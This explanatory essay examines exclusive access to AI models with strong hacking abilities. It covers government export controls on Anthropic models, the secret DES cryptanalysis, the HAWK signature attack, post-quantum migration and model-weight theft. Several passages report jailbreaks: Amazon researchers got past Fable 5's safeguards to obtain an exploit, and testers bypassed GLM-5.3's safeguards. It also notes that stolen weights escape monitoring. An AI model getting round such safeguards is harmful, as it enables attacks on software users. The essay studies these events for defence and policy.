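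Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of these safeguards, because the classifiers are separate programs on the developer's servers. Anthropic's classifiers also have no effect on other companies' open-weight models. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis on the law and national security website Just Security, argues that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with dangerous abilities has them, including Chinese open models, and predicts that this will take regulation and negotiation. GLM-5.3 came out before any such agreement existed, and Anthropic's testers got past its safeguards with simple tricks.

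### Who should get in first?

Anthropic and OpenAI initially took different approaches. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of partners because it did not yet have safeguards for a wider release, and because a few companies maintain software that nearly everyone uses. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with filters and let defenders apply for looser ones. OpenAI's approach reaches more people, but it was easier to adopt because GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

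By the autumn, the two companies had similar systems. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a three-level programme for security professionals and moved Glasswing's existing members to the level called Specialized Access. Since November, approved security teams have also been able to apply for Mythos 5.2. Starting small was reasonable in April, but the main reason for it weakened once Anthropic had working safeguards and a way to vet applicants.

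Just Security raises concerns about organizations without early access, such as schools, hospitals and utilities. Many of them may move to cloud services run by the few companies that have it. That could improve their security, but it would make them more dependent on those companies. European governments had little access in the spring and asked why a private American firm should make decisions that affected their national security.

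A school and a small security company need different things. The school has nobody to run Mythos 5, so it would gain more from automatic updates, a better-protected cloud service or a product that delivers tested patches. The security company may have the skill to use the model directly, and it competes with Glasswing partners such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Without access, it loses customers as well as protection. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and lobbying favours firms with money and contacts.

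The US think tank Stimson Center makes the most general objection in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies while drawing money and attention away from stronger defences. It points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget. Stimson also fears that other countries will turn to Chinese models if the United States can cut off their access at will.

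Stimson uses a distillation case to illustrate the power this gives a company. Anthropic told Fable 5 users when a weaker model was answering, unless it suspected them of distillation. AI researchers objected that this misled users, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible too. Secrecy could have made the filter harder to evade, but honest researchers might have unknowingly published results from the wrong model.

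Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, so its objection is strongest against restrictions that continue after an exclusive-access window ends. In June it expected an open model with the same abilities within a year, and GLM-5.3 arrived about two months later. Once attackers can download a comparable model, keeping honest users away from the original protects people much less.

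Anthropic and OpenAI also have a conflict of interest, because they sell access to the models they ration. That is a good reason to have someone else check who gets access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best place for such large security projects. This body could publish its admission rules and hear appeals from applicants it rejected, but it would need to decide quickly to be useful within a window of a few months.

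### The US government as gatekeeper

The US government was already involved in Anthropic's choice of partners in the spring. Just Security cites reports that the administration was resisting a plan to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing. Relations between the government and the company were poor because in March the Defense Department had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

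An executive order issued on 2 June provided for government review of selected models for up to 30 days before release. According to an October 2026 analysis by the legal website Lawfare, the order makes the review framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government's later actions amount to a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

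Early testing lets the government check a developer's claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, but it can also delay defenders. If nobody outside the government could use the model during the 30 days of testing, rivals would keep catching up while defenders waited. Thirty days would have been about a fifth of the Mythos Preview window. Giving trusted defenders access at the same time as the government would avoid most of this delay.

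On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the government took a much stronger step by sending Anthropic an order under export-control law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

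The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If those tests are right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

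The government could not have known on 12 June that the jailbreak was minor, and a company that wants to sell its model has an incentive to play down such a finding. There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale. The draft scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure.

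Even if the jailbreak had been more serious, nationality would have been a poor way to decide who could use the model. A foreign engineer at a vetted bank is usually a smaller risk than an anonymous American with a new account. A narrower order could have suspended the public model and let approved defenders keep using theirs. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so Glasswing partners could presumably return to Mythos Preview. But they lost the newer model in the middle of the window.

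On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce". By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked ordinary coding and debugging more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It still wants Congress to set clear rules for when officials can block a release.

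Defenders outside the US waited longer for access. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international partners. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it at first. By then, attackers in any country could download GLM-5.3.

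## What did a secret head start do for the DES cipher?

Few people could use Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, but the public knew it existed. In the 1970s, by contrast, the computer company IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, secretly knew a powerful way to break ciphers. IBM designed a new cipher, DES, to resist it, and the method stayed secret for about sixteen years.

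The main account of this head start is *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the cipher's designers. According to the paper, a bank had asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record the message authorising a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US National Bureau of Standards adopted in 1977.

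The bureau published the full algorithm but not the reasons for its design. IBM's team knew by 1974 about the method now called differential cryptanalysis, which it called the "T attack". After talks with the NSA, IBM withheld the design criteria because publishing them would have revealed the attack and taken away an advantage the United States had over other countries. The journalist Steven Levy quotes Walter Tuchman, a member of the team, as saying that they numbered their documents and locked them in safes at the NSA's request.

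### How the attack works

DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and mixes them over 16 rounds. In each round, it combines one half with part of the key using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It then passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which takes six bits and returns four.

Even without the key, which they would need to follow a message through the rounds, an attacker can follow the difference between two messages. For example, the six-bit inputs 101100 and 011000 have an XOR of 110100. If the secret key bits are 010011, XORing them with each input gives 111111 and 001011, which still differ by 110100. Any other key bits would leave the same difference, because they flip the same positions in both inputs.

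The S-box then changes the difference. Its 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs that differ by 110100. If the S-box spread these pairs evenly over the 16 possible output differences, each difference would come from two pairs. In one DES S-box, only eight of the 16 ever occur, and 0010 comes from eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who guesses 0010 is therefore right a quarter of the time, compared with a sixteenth if the spread were even.

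This unevenness also reveals key bits. The eight pairs contain 16 inputs, so an attacker who sees the output difference 0010 can narrow the 64 possible inputs to 16. If he knows the message bits that went in, only 16 values remain for the six key bits, and further pairs eliminate most of those. Against full DES, he does this in the outer rounds, where he can see enough of the text, but he first needs a pair whose difference has changed as predicted in all the rounds between.

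IBM made such pairs extremely rare. No output difference could come from more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each S-box that receives a difference cuts the attacker's chance to a quarter or less of what it was. Other rules made differences spread to more S-boxes. For example, changing one input bit of an S-box has to change at least two output bits.

The attacker's best remaining option was a pattern that affects three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. IBM had foreseen this too, and chose and arranged the tables to make the pattern as unlikely as it could. The three predictions all come true with probability

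7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192

or about 1 in 234. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who discovered the attack independently, found ways to avoid predicting some of the first and last rounds. The pattern then has to hold for only 12 rounds, six of which involve S-boxes. The chance of that is 1 in 234^6, or about 1 in 160 trillion, and the attack needs roughly that many messages. If the three tables had given the attacker a 1 in 50 chance, about 16 billion messages would have been enough, ten thousand times fewer.

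### What the attack cost against DES and its rivals

The attacker has to choose these 160 trillion messages and get a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt them. At a million messages a second, this would take more than five years. Trying all 72 quadrillion keys takes more computation, but the attacker needs only one or two known messages and can use his own computers. Coppersmith therefore considered differential cryptanalysis infeasible against DES, even though Biham and Shamir's figure is lower than the number of keys.

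Designers who didn't know about the attack did much worse. In 1987 the Japanese telecoms company NTT published FEAL, a cipher meant to run faster than DES in software. Its first version had four rounds, and in 1990 Sean Murphy showed how to break it with 20 chosen messages. NTT increased the number of rounds to eight and eventually recommended 32. FEAL's weakness came partly from having so few rounds, so the gap between 20 and 160 trillion messages isn't due to the S-boxes alone. But by 1987 IBM had known about the attack for thirteen years, and if it had published the attack, NTT's designers could have tested FEAL against it.

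Biham and Shamir began working on the method in 1988. At a conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES without explaining how it worked. The two published the method starting in 1990. They found that full DES resisted it surprisingly well and that small changes to the cipher would have made DES much weaker.

### A durable gain with two gaps

DES users were already safe from the new attack when they first heard of it. They didn't have to install a patch or understand why the tables looked as they did. The protection also outlasted DES, because Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with two or three keys, uses the same S-boxes. The US government allowed its agencies to encrypt new data with Triple DES until the end of 2023.

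This was possible because IBM learned of the attack before the design was final. It could choose better tables at little cost to its customers. If the team had discovered the attack in 1980, banks would already have owned machines with the old tables, and other experts would have realized from the replacements that something was wrong.

The S-boxes gave less protection against an attack that IBM had not planned for. In 1993 the cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which looks for simple equations between input and output bits that hold noticeably more or less than half the time. With enough messages, even a small bias reveals key bits. In the fifth S-box, the XOR of all four output bits equals one particular input bit for only 12 of the 64 inputs, whereas an unbiased table would give 32.

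IBM had required that no single output bit come too close to a linear function of the inputs. As far as Coppersmith remembered, it had no such rule for combinations of output bits. That rule would have covered the bias in the fifth S-box. Matsui's attack needs about 2^43 (9 trillion) messages, roughly an eighteenth of what Biham and Shamir's needs, and the attacker doesn't have to choose them. Collecting that many messages from one machine is still very hard, so the attack was never a practical threat to most users. But it shows that the secret knowledge had protected DES only against the attack its designers knew.

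The 56-bit key was a much bigger weakness, and people saw it from the start. Some versions of Lucifer, IBM's earlier cipher, had keys of up to 128 bits. In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards estimated that a machine able to try every DES key in a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. That put the attack beyond ordinary criminals, but a large government could eventually manage it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. With a key only eight bits longer, the same search would have taken more than a year and a half.

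The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), which addressed allegations of improper influence, found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Whether or not the NSA intended this, it helped make DES more resistant to shortcut attacks but easier to break by trying every key. That combination would suit an agency with more computing power than anyone else.

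### Who paid for the secrecy?

Keeping the design criteria secret made people suspect a back door, since the tables looked arbitrary and the NSA had been involved. Tuchman's assurance that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire" did not settle the matter, because outsiders could not check it. Some researchers recovered several of the design rules by studying the tables, but the suspicion eased only after Biham and Shamir published. Coppersmith confirmed the rules in 1994, writing that IBM had been hiding the cipher's strengths rather than its weaknesses.

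He was defending his own work and says he has strong opinions about it. His account of the motives rests largely on his word, but anyone can check the claim about the tables by counting the pairs and comparing them with those of a random table.

The secrecy did little for DES users after 1977. Their cipher already resisted the attack, so publishing the attack would hardly have harmed them. Secrecy protected the NSA's ability to read other people's ciphers, including those of companies and allies who did not know they were exposed. Publication would have put users of weak ciphers at risk until they switched, which is a good reason to delay it for some years. But the intelligence reason for secrecy had no natural end date, and the attack stayed secret until two outsiders found it.

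### HAWK: an attack made public

Anthropic faced a similar choice in 2026 over HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers wanted signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and had entered the scheme in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards. By May HAWK had passed two rounds of review, and NIST asked for more analysis of the mathematical problem behind it.

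That problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's secret key is the transformation that disguises a simple lattice. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size. That reduction would halve the scheme's bits of security, where each bit doubles an attacker's work. But nobody had shown how to find such a symmetry.

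Claude Mythos Preview found an attack. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding and checking it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The one researcher who worked with the model was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

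*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that the attack reduces the number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes proposed for real use. That is still far more than any computer can perform. For HAWK-256, a weak version that the designers offered as a target, the number fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program should recover a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on one large server.

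Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers, who had had at least four weeks to check it, withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the lost security but sacrificed HAWK's main attraction, which was that it was small and fast. IBM, by contrast, had been able to strengthen DES's tables without giving up what made the cipher useful.

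### Would silence have worked in 2026?

A secret attack on HAWK would probably not have stayed secret for long. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later in the same week as Anthropic's announcement, though the announcement may have helped. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells cryptographic audits, points to better evidence on NIST's mailing list. Another researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to develop a different, weaker attack, and his draft was dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic published.

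*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains why others were so close. The attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no new mathematics. Many people can now run models that are good at such work. By Rescorla's reasoning about software flaws, the case for publishing a weakness is stronger when others are more likely to find it.

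Hiding the reason for a design change may also be harder than it was in the 1970s. The DES tables were public for about fifteen years before anyone outside IBM and the NSA published the attack they resisted. Today, if a designer made an unexplained change to a cipher, other people would probably ask capable models what it was for.

Openness also helps catch attacks that don't work. In June, four researchers had published what they thought might be a far more damaging attack on HAWK, because the computation it needed would grow only slowly with the size of the key. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes how Saarinen spent about two days building a version of the attack with help from two AI models. One of the attack's assumptions failed, and he published the correction ten days after the original paper. If only the designers and a government agency had seen the claim, fewer people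 could have found the mistake, and the designers might have withdrawn HAWK for the wrong reason.

HAWK is still a poor guide for ciphers already in use, because no bank or browser relied on it and publication endangered nobody. A practical attack on a widely used cipher would expose its users until they replaced it, which can take years. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers have not yet agreed on how to handle such a discovery.

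Anthropic tried a short private review in November, after its models found a theoretical quantum attack on mathematical problems related to two standards already in use. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that the US government and outside cryptologists received drafts before publication. Several members of a group of 21 cryptographers had the results two weeks early, and the group published its assessment on the same day as Anthropic's papers, finding no practical threat to the standards. Two weeks was enough time to give users a reliable explanation along with the news, but would not have been enough to replace a broken cipher.

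## What does the move to post-quantum cryptography teach about starting early?

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards related to Anthropic's November attack, are forms of post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. Organisations are adopting them to replace encryption that a large quantum computer would break, though nobody has built one yet. Experts have known about the threat since 1994 and have had standard replacements since 2024, but the switch is far from finished.

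### Harvest now, decrypt later

When two computers connect over the internet, they use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper can't work out. The two main methods are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. An ordinary computer might need billions of years to find them for a typical 2,048-bit key, according to Physics World. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer find the primes quickly. The same algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography.

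Encryption with a single shared key is much safer from quantum attacks. In *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) estimate that a quantum attack on AES-128, a modern successor to DES, would still take about 2^64 sequential steps.

Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026). According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Quantum Computing* (2026), most industry experts expect a quantum computer that can break this encryption, possibly as soon as the 2030s, and some predict it within 10 to 20 years.

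### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has enough time. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the years it needs to change its encryption, and z the years until a capable quantum computer exists. Some of its data will be exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 30 years (x), changing its systems takes five (y), and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 15. Then x + y is 35, far more than 15. An attacker who records a file today can read it when the computer arrives, 15 years too early. A file recorded just before the hospital finishes the change can be read 20 years too early.

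The latest safe time to start is z − x − y years from now. For this hospital the result is −20, so it needed to start 20 years ago. No standard replacement existed then, so the hospital could not have avoided the problem. It can still limit the damage, because each year it cuts from the migration protects a year's worth of new records.

The contents of a web session in which someone orders groceries might matter for only a day. With x close to zero and the same five-year migration, the shop can wait ten years to start. But if the machine arrives in four years, even these sessions will be exposed during the last year of the migration. The test depends on the data rather than the technology, so a web session in which a patient reads test results falls in the same category as the medical records.

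### How large would the machine have to be?

The most uncertain of the three numbers is z. It depends partly on how many qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) an attack needs. Physical qubits are error-prone, so engineers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit.

Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, estimated that fewer than a million physical qubits could break an RSA-2048 key in under a week. In 2019, he and a colleague had estimated 20 million. Both estimates assumed the same hardware, so the reduction comes entirely from better methods. The new method works with the remainders left when the 2,048-bit number is divided by thousands of small primes, instead of holding the full number. It also stores idle qubits and prepares the special states used up during the calculation more efficiently.

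Later estimates are lower still:

| Design and date | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard grid, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Standard grid, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pinnacle, early 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Standard grid, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

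The smallest machines in the table may not be the easiest to build. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others and relies on error correction that nobody has simulated thoroughly. Cat qubits are circuits that strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* requires each cat qubit to avoid that error for about 100 years, far longer than anyone has measured. If each avoided it for only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of the researchers behind this estimate work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits.

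Even the more conventional designs depend on optimistic assumptions. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's figure assumes a chip with no defective qubits. Today's machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits, according to Żarski and colleagues, and their error rates are too high for such long calculations. The falling estimates are still bad news for anyone planning a migration, because the machine engineers need to build is now much smaller. Toner similarly argued that reaching a fixed level of AI capability gets cheaper every year.

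### How AI affects the estimates

AI has begun to help reduce the hardware that quantum attacks would need. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a team that gave a language model a mathematical description of one family of error-correcting codes. The model found a code that needs four atoms for each logical qubit and withstands 20 to 24 serious errors. An earlier high-performing code needed 12 atoms for each logical qubit and withstood up to 12 errors. The model also found an efficient way to work out which errors had occurred.

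Another example is ECDSA.fail, an open contest to improve the most resource-intensive step in attacking elliptic-curve cryptography. Żarski and colleagues report that by late July the best entry scored more than 50% better than the reference circuit on a measure that multiplies qubits by operations. The comparison is rough because resources are counted differently for the two circuits. AI did only part of this work, and Gidney's 20-fold reduction drew on methods that researchers had published in 2023 and 2024. It is therefore too early to say how many years AI has taken off z.

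AI has done less to threaten RSA on ordinary computers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle chips to factor a record 896-bit RSA number, but that 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach.

Researchers also disagree about how much to publish. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), Gidney recalls finding a way to cut the resources needed to attack elliptic curves by a factor of ten, and then meeting objections to publishing it. In March, Babbush and colleagues published the resources their attack would need, along with a zero-knowledge proof that let others check that they had a matching circuit without seeing it. About two months later, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) openly described a circuit with 1.5% more qubits and 6.5%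 to 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations.

IBM's secret about DES had lasted sixteen years. The proof was still useful, because it gave defenders better evidence about z, the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption, without giving attackers the circuit. Similarly, an AI developer could try letting outsiders verify what a model can do before publishing its methods.

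### How far has the migration got?

NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a key. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for digital signatures.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order moved the US government's deadline for switching to post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 2031, so agencies may have an extra year for part of the work. New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Google aims to finish its own switch in 2029. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will also deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, meaning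 that agencies may still use them but must accept the risk.

Few agencies seem ready for these dates. GAO checked whether 24 agencies had listed their vulnerable cryptography, worked out the cost of replacing it and planned tests, and found that none had fully done all three. GAO issued the original, non-public version of its report in September 2025, so some agencies may have caught up since.

Web browsing has moved much faster. Cloudflare switched on post-quantum key agreement by default in October 2022, according to PPC Land, and by late 2025 it protected 52% of the human web traffic Cloudflare handled. The protected share of all requests, including those from bots, rose from 32% in the third quarter of 2025 to 57% a year later, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). Web browsing was the easy part to upgrade because a few companies make most browsers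 and run many of the servers, and they can update both remotely.

Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, reports that MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found that products with post-quantum key agreement were already shipping, but post-quantum signatures lagged. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that companies put key agreement first because it protects today's data from being decrypted later. Someone who can forge today's login signatures in 2040 gains nothing from it, because those logins will be long over.

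Equipment with a long life is an exception. An electricity meter that accepts any software update with a valid RSA signature will accept forged ones in 2040 if nobody has changed it. Żarski and colleagues consider authentication and slow radio links the hardest part of the change for industry, partly because post-quantum keys and signatures are larger. Some old technology can be adapted, though. Johnson (2026) reports in *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV cards shows new encryption can work* that the US General Services Administration has begun running post-quantum encryption on employees' identity cards.

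### Making the next change cheaper

The new standards may need replacing too. Like the withdrawn HAWK, ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic's November attack is far from practical use. Against the smallest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured part of the lattice, whereas the standards add strength by using more parts of the same size. But the group expects someone to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice.

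It recommends continuing the migration and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace one algorithm with another, a property called crypto-agility. Suppose a bank spends three years finding everywhere it uses encryption, three rebuilding its systems so that the algorithm can be replaced, and two testing and installing the new one. If it keeps its records up to date, the next change takes only the two years of testing and installation, so y in Mosca's inequality falls from eight to two.

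Hybrids combine two methods, so an attacker has to break both. This can protect messages that the attacker has already recorded, which agility can't do. A common hybrid pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, which helps if someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. But a quantum computer that could break ML-KEM would break the elliptic curve as well. CIRG therefore encourages combining methods with different mathematical foundations. One candidate is HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes and which NIST selected for standardisation in 2025.

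Supporting several algorithms also creates a risk if nobody removes the old ones. Pappalardo and colleagues cite a 2015 scan in which 8.4% of the million most popular websites still accepted 512-bit "export grade" keys, a weak type left over from US export rules of the 1990s. Attackers could trick a browser and server into using them. An agile system has to make it easy to remove algorithms as well as add them.

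### What carries over to AI windows

Replacing widely shared technology can take decades, even when the threat is known and a working fix exists. NIST published AES in 2001, but US agencies could go on using Triple DES for another 22 years. Some of that delay reflects a lack of urgency, since Triple DES was slow but still fairly safe. A few well-placed companies can make changes quickly when they decide to act, as the rapid change in web browsers shows. But industrial equipment may stay in service for 20 years, and no AI model can shorten that by finding flaws in the equipment sooner.

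It is cheapest to deal with such equipment before buying it. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, and Otto reports that in its advisory the agency treats replaceability as at least as important as strength. A water company could likewise refuse to buy controllers that can't receive updates, years before any model can attack them.

Defenders also have to choose which forecast to plan around. Suppose x is five years and y is eight, a total of 13. If the quantum computer arrives in 15 years, the middle of the 10-to-20-year range, an organisation can wait two years before starting. If it arrives in ten, the organisation is already three years late. Planning for the early date is safer, since starting too soon usually does much less harm than exposing the data. AI can also advance faster than forecast, and Anthropic's June estimate of when rivals would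 catch up with Mythos Preview turned out to be too slow.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to the harm from acting late. A hospital can patch a software flaw at any time before an attacker uses it, and even a late patch prevents all later attacks through that flaw. But if the hospital changes its encryption late, it can't protect records that attackers have already copied. Applying Mosca's inequality to most software therefore overstates the case for starting early, though the inequality fits cases where the harm is irreversible, such as the release of a pathogen.

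Defenders preparing for quantum computers also know which cryptographic methods Shor's algorithm threatens, so an agency can in principle list every system that uses them and replace each one. Nobody could have written a similar list of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview would find, so defenders against AI attacks have to rely more on measures that work against many kinds of attack, such as isolation and fast updates.

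The first quantum attackers will probably be able to break very few keys. The cat-qubit machine would need about an hour to break one elliptic-curve key, or roughly 8,500 a year if it ran constantly, and browsers and servers normally agree on a new key for each session. The machine's owner would therefore save it for the most valuable secrets. By contrast, anyone with enough chips can run many copies of GLM-5.3 at once, which makes ordinary businesses worth attacking from the start.

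## Why does theft cost more than the months by which a model ages?

An exclusive-access window for AI can end overnight if someone steals the model's weights, whereas defenders will probably get some warning before a quantum computer can break today's encryption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed case of such a theft as of December 2025, so any estimate of the damage depends on assumptions. Some people expect the damage to be small because AI models go out of date quickly.

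### How fast a stolen model ages

Models depreciated very quickly in 2026, losing value as newer ones overtook them. Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview in April, then released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. At that rate of about one new model every ten weeks, a thief who took Mythos Preview in April would have been three versions behind by mid-November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If this acceleration continues, stolen models will age even faster.

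Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief would also struggle to make money from the weights. Russia, for example, could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale. The weights reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it, so the thief can't learn from them how to build the next one. Few buyers would pay much for a stolen model if a free one is only a couple of months behind.

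Rivals also have an alternative to theft. US security agencies say that Chinese companies are using distillation to copy American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). A company that can copy part of a model's ability from its answers gains less by stealing the weights.

The value of a theft also shrinks faster than the lag between models. Suppose a rival steals a model six months ahead of its best one, while its own research keeps pace with the leader's. The stolen model's advantage starts at six months and is gone after six months. If the rival is only three months behind, the advantage is half as large and lasts half as long, so the theft is worth about a quarter as much. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. By this reasoning, that drop alone would roughly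 halve the value of a theft to a developer at the level of the best open models.

### What a newer model doesn't change

Sella Nevo, who directs a centre on biological threats and new technologies at RAND, answered this argument in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said it depends on what the thief wants. He agreed that in a contest between countries for the best models, newer models make a stolen one less valuable. But he was more worried about misuse, because someone who can do something terrible with a model can still do it a few months later, however good the company's next model is.

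Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets applies to theft. A hospital's computers become harder to break into only when someone fixes or isolates them, not when Anthropic releases a better model. A stolen hacking model therefore becomes less useful only as its targets become more secure, which may take days for a web browser and years for a water plant.

Nevo also noted that a thief escapes the developer's monitoring and safeguards. RAND (2024) concluded that running stolen weights requires only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. It put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

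Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they included a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who were producing exploits. Anthropic could not have cut these people off if they had been running a stolen copy, because it would not have controlled their access.

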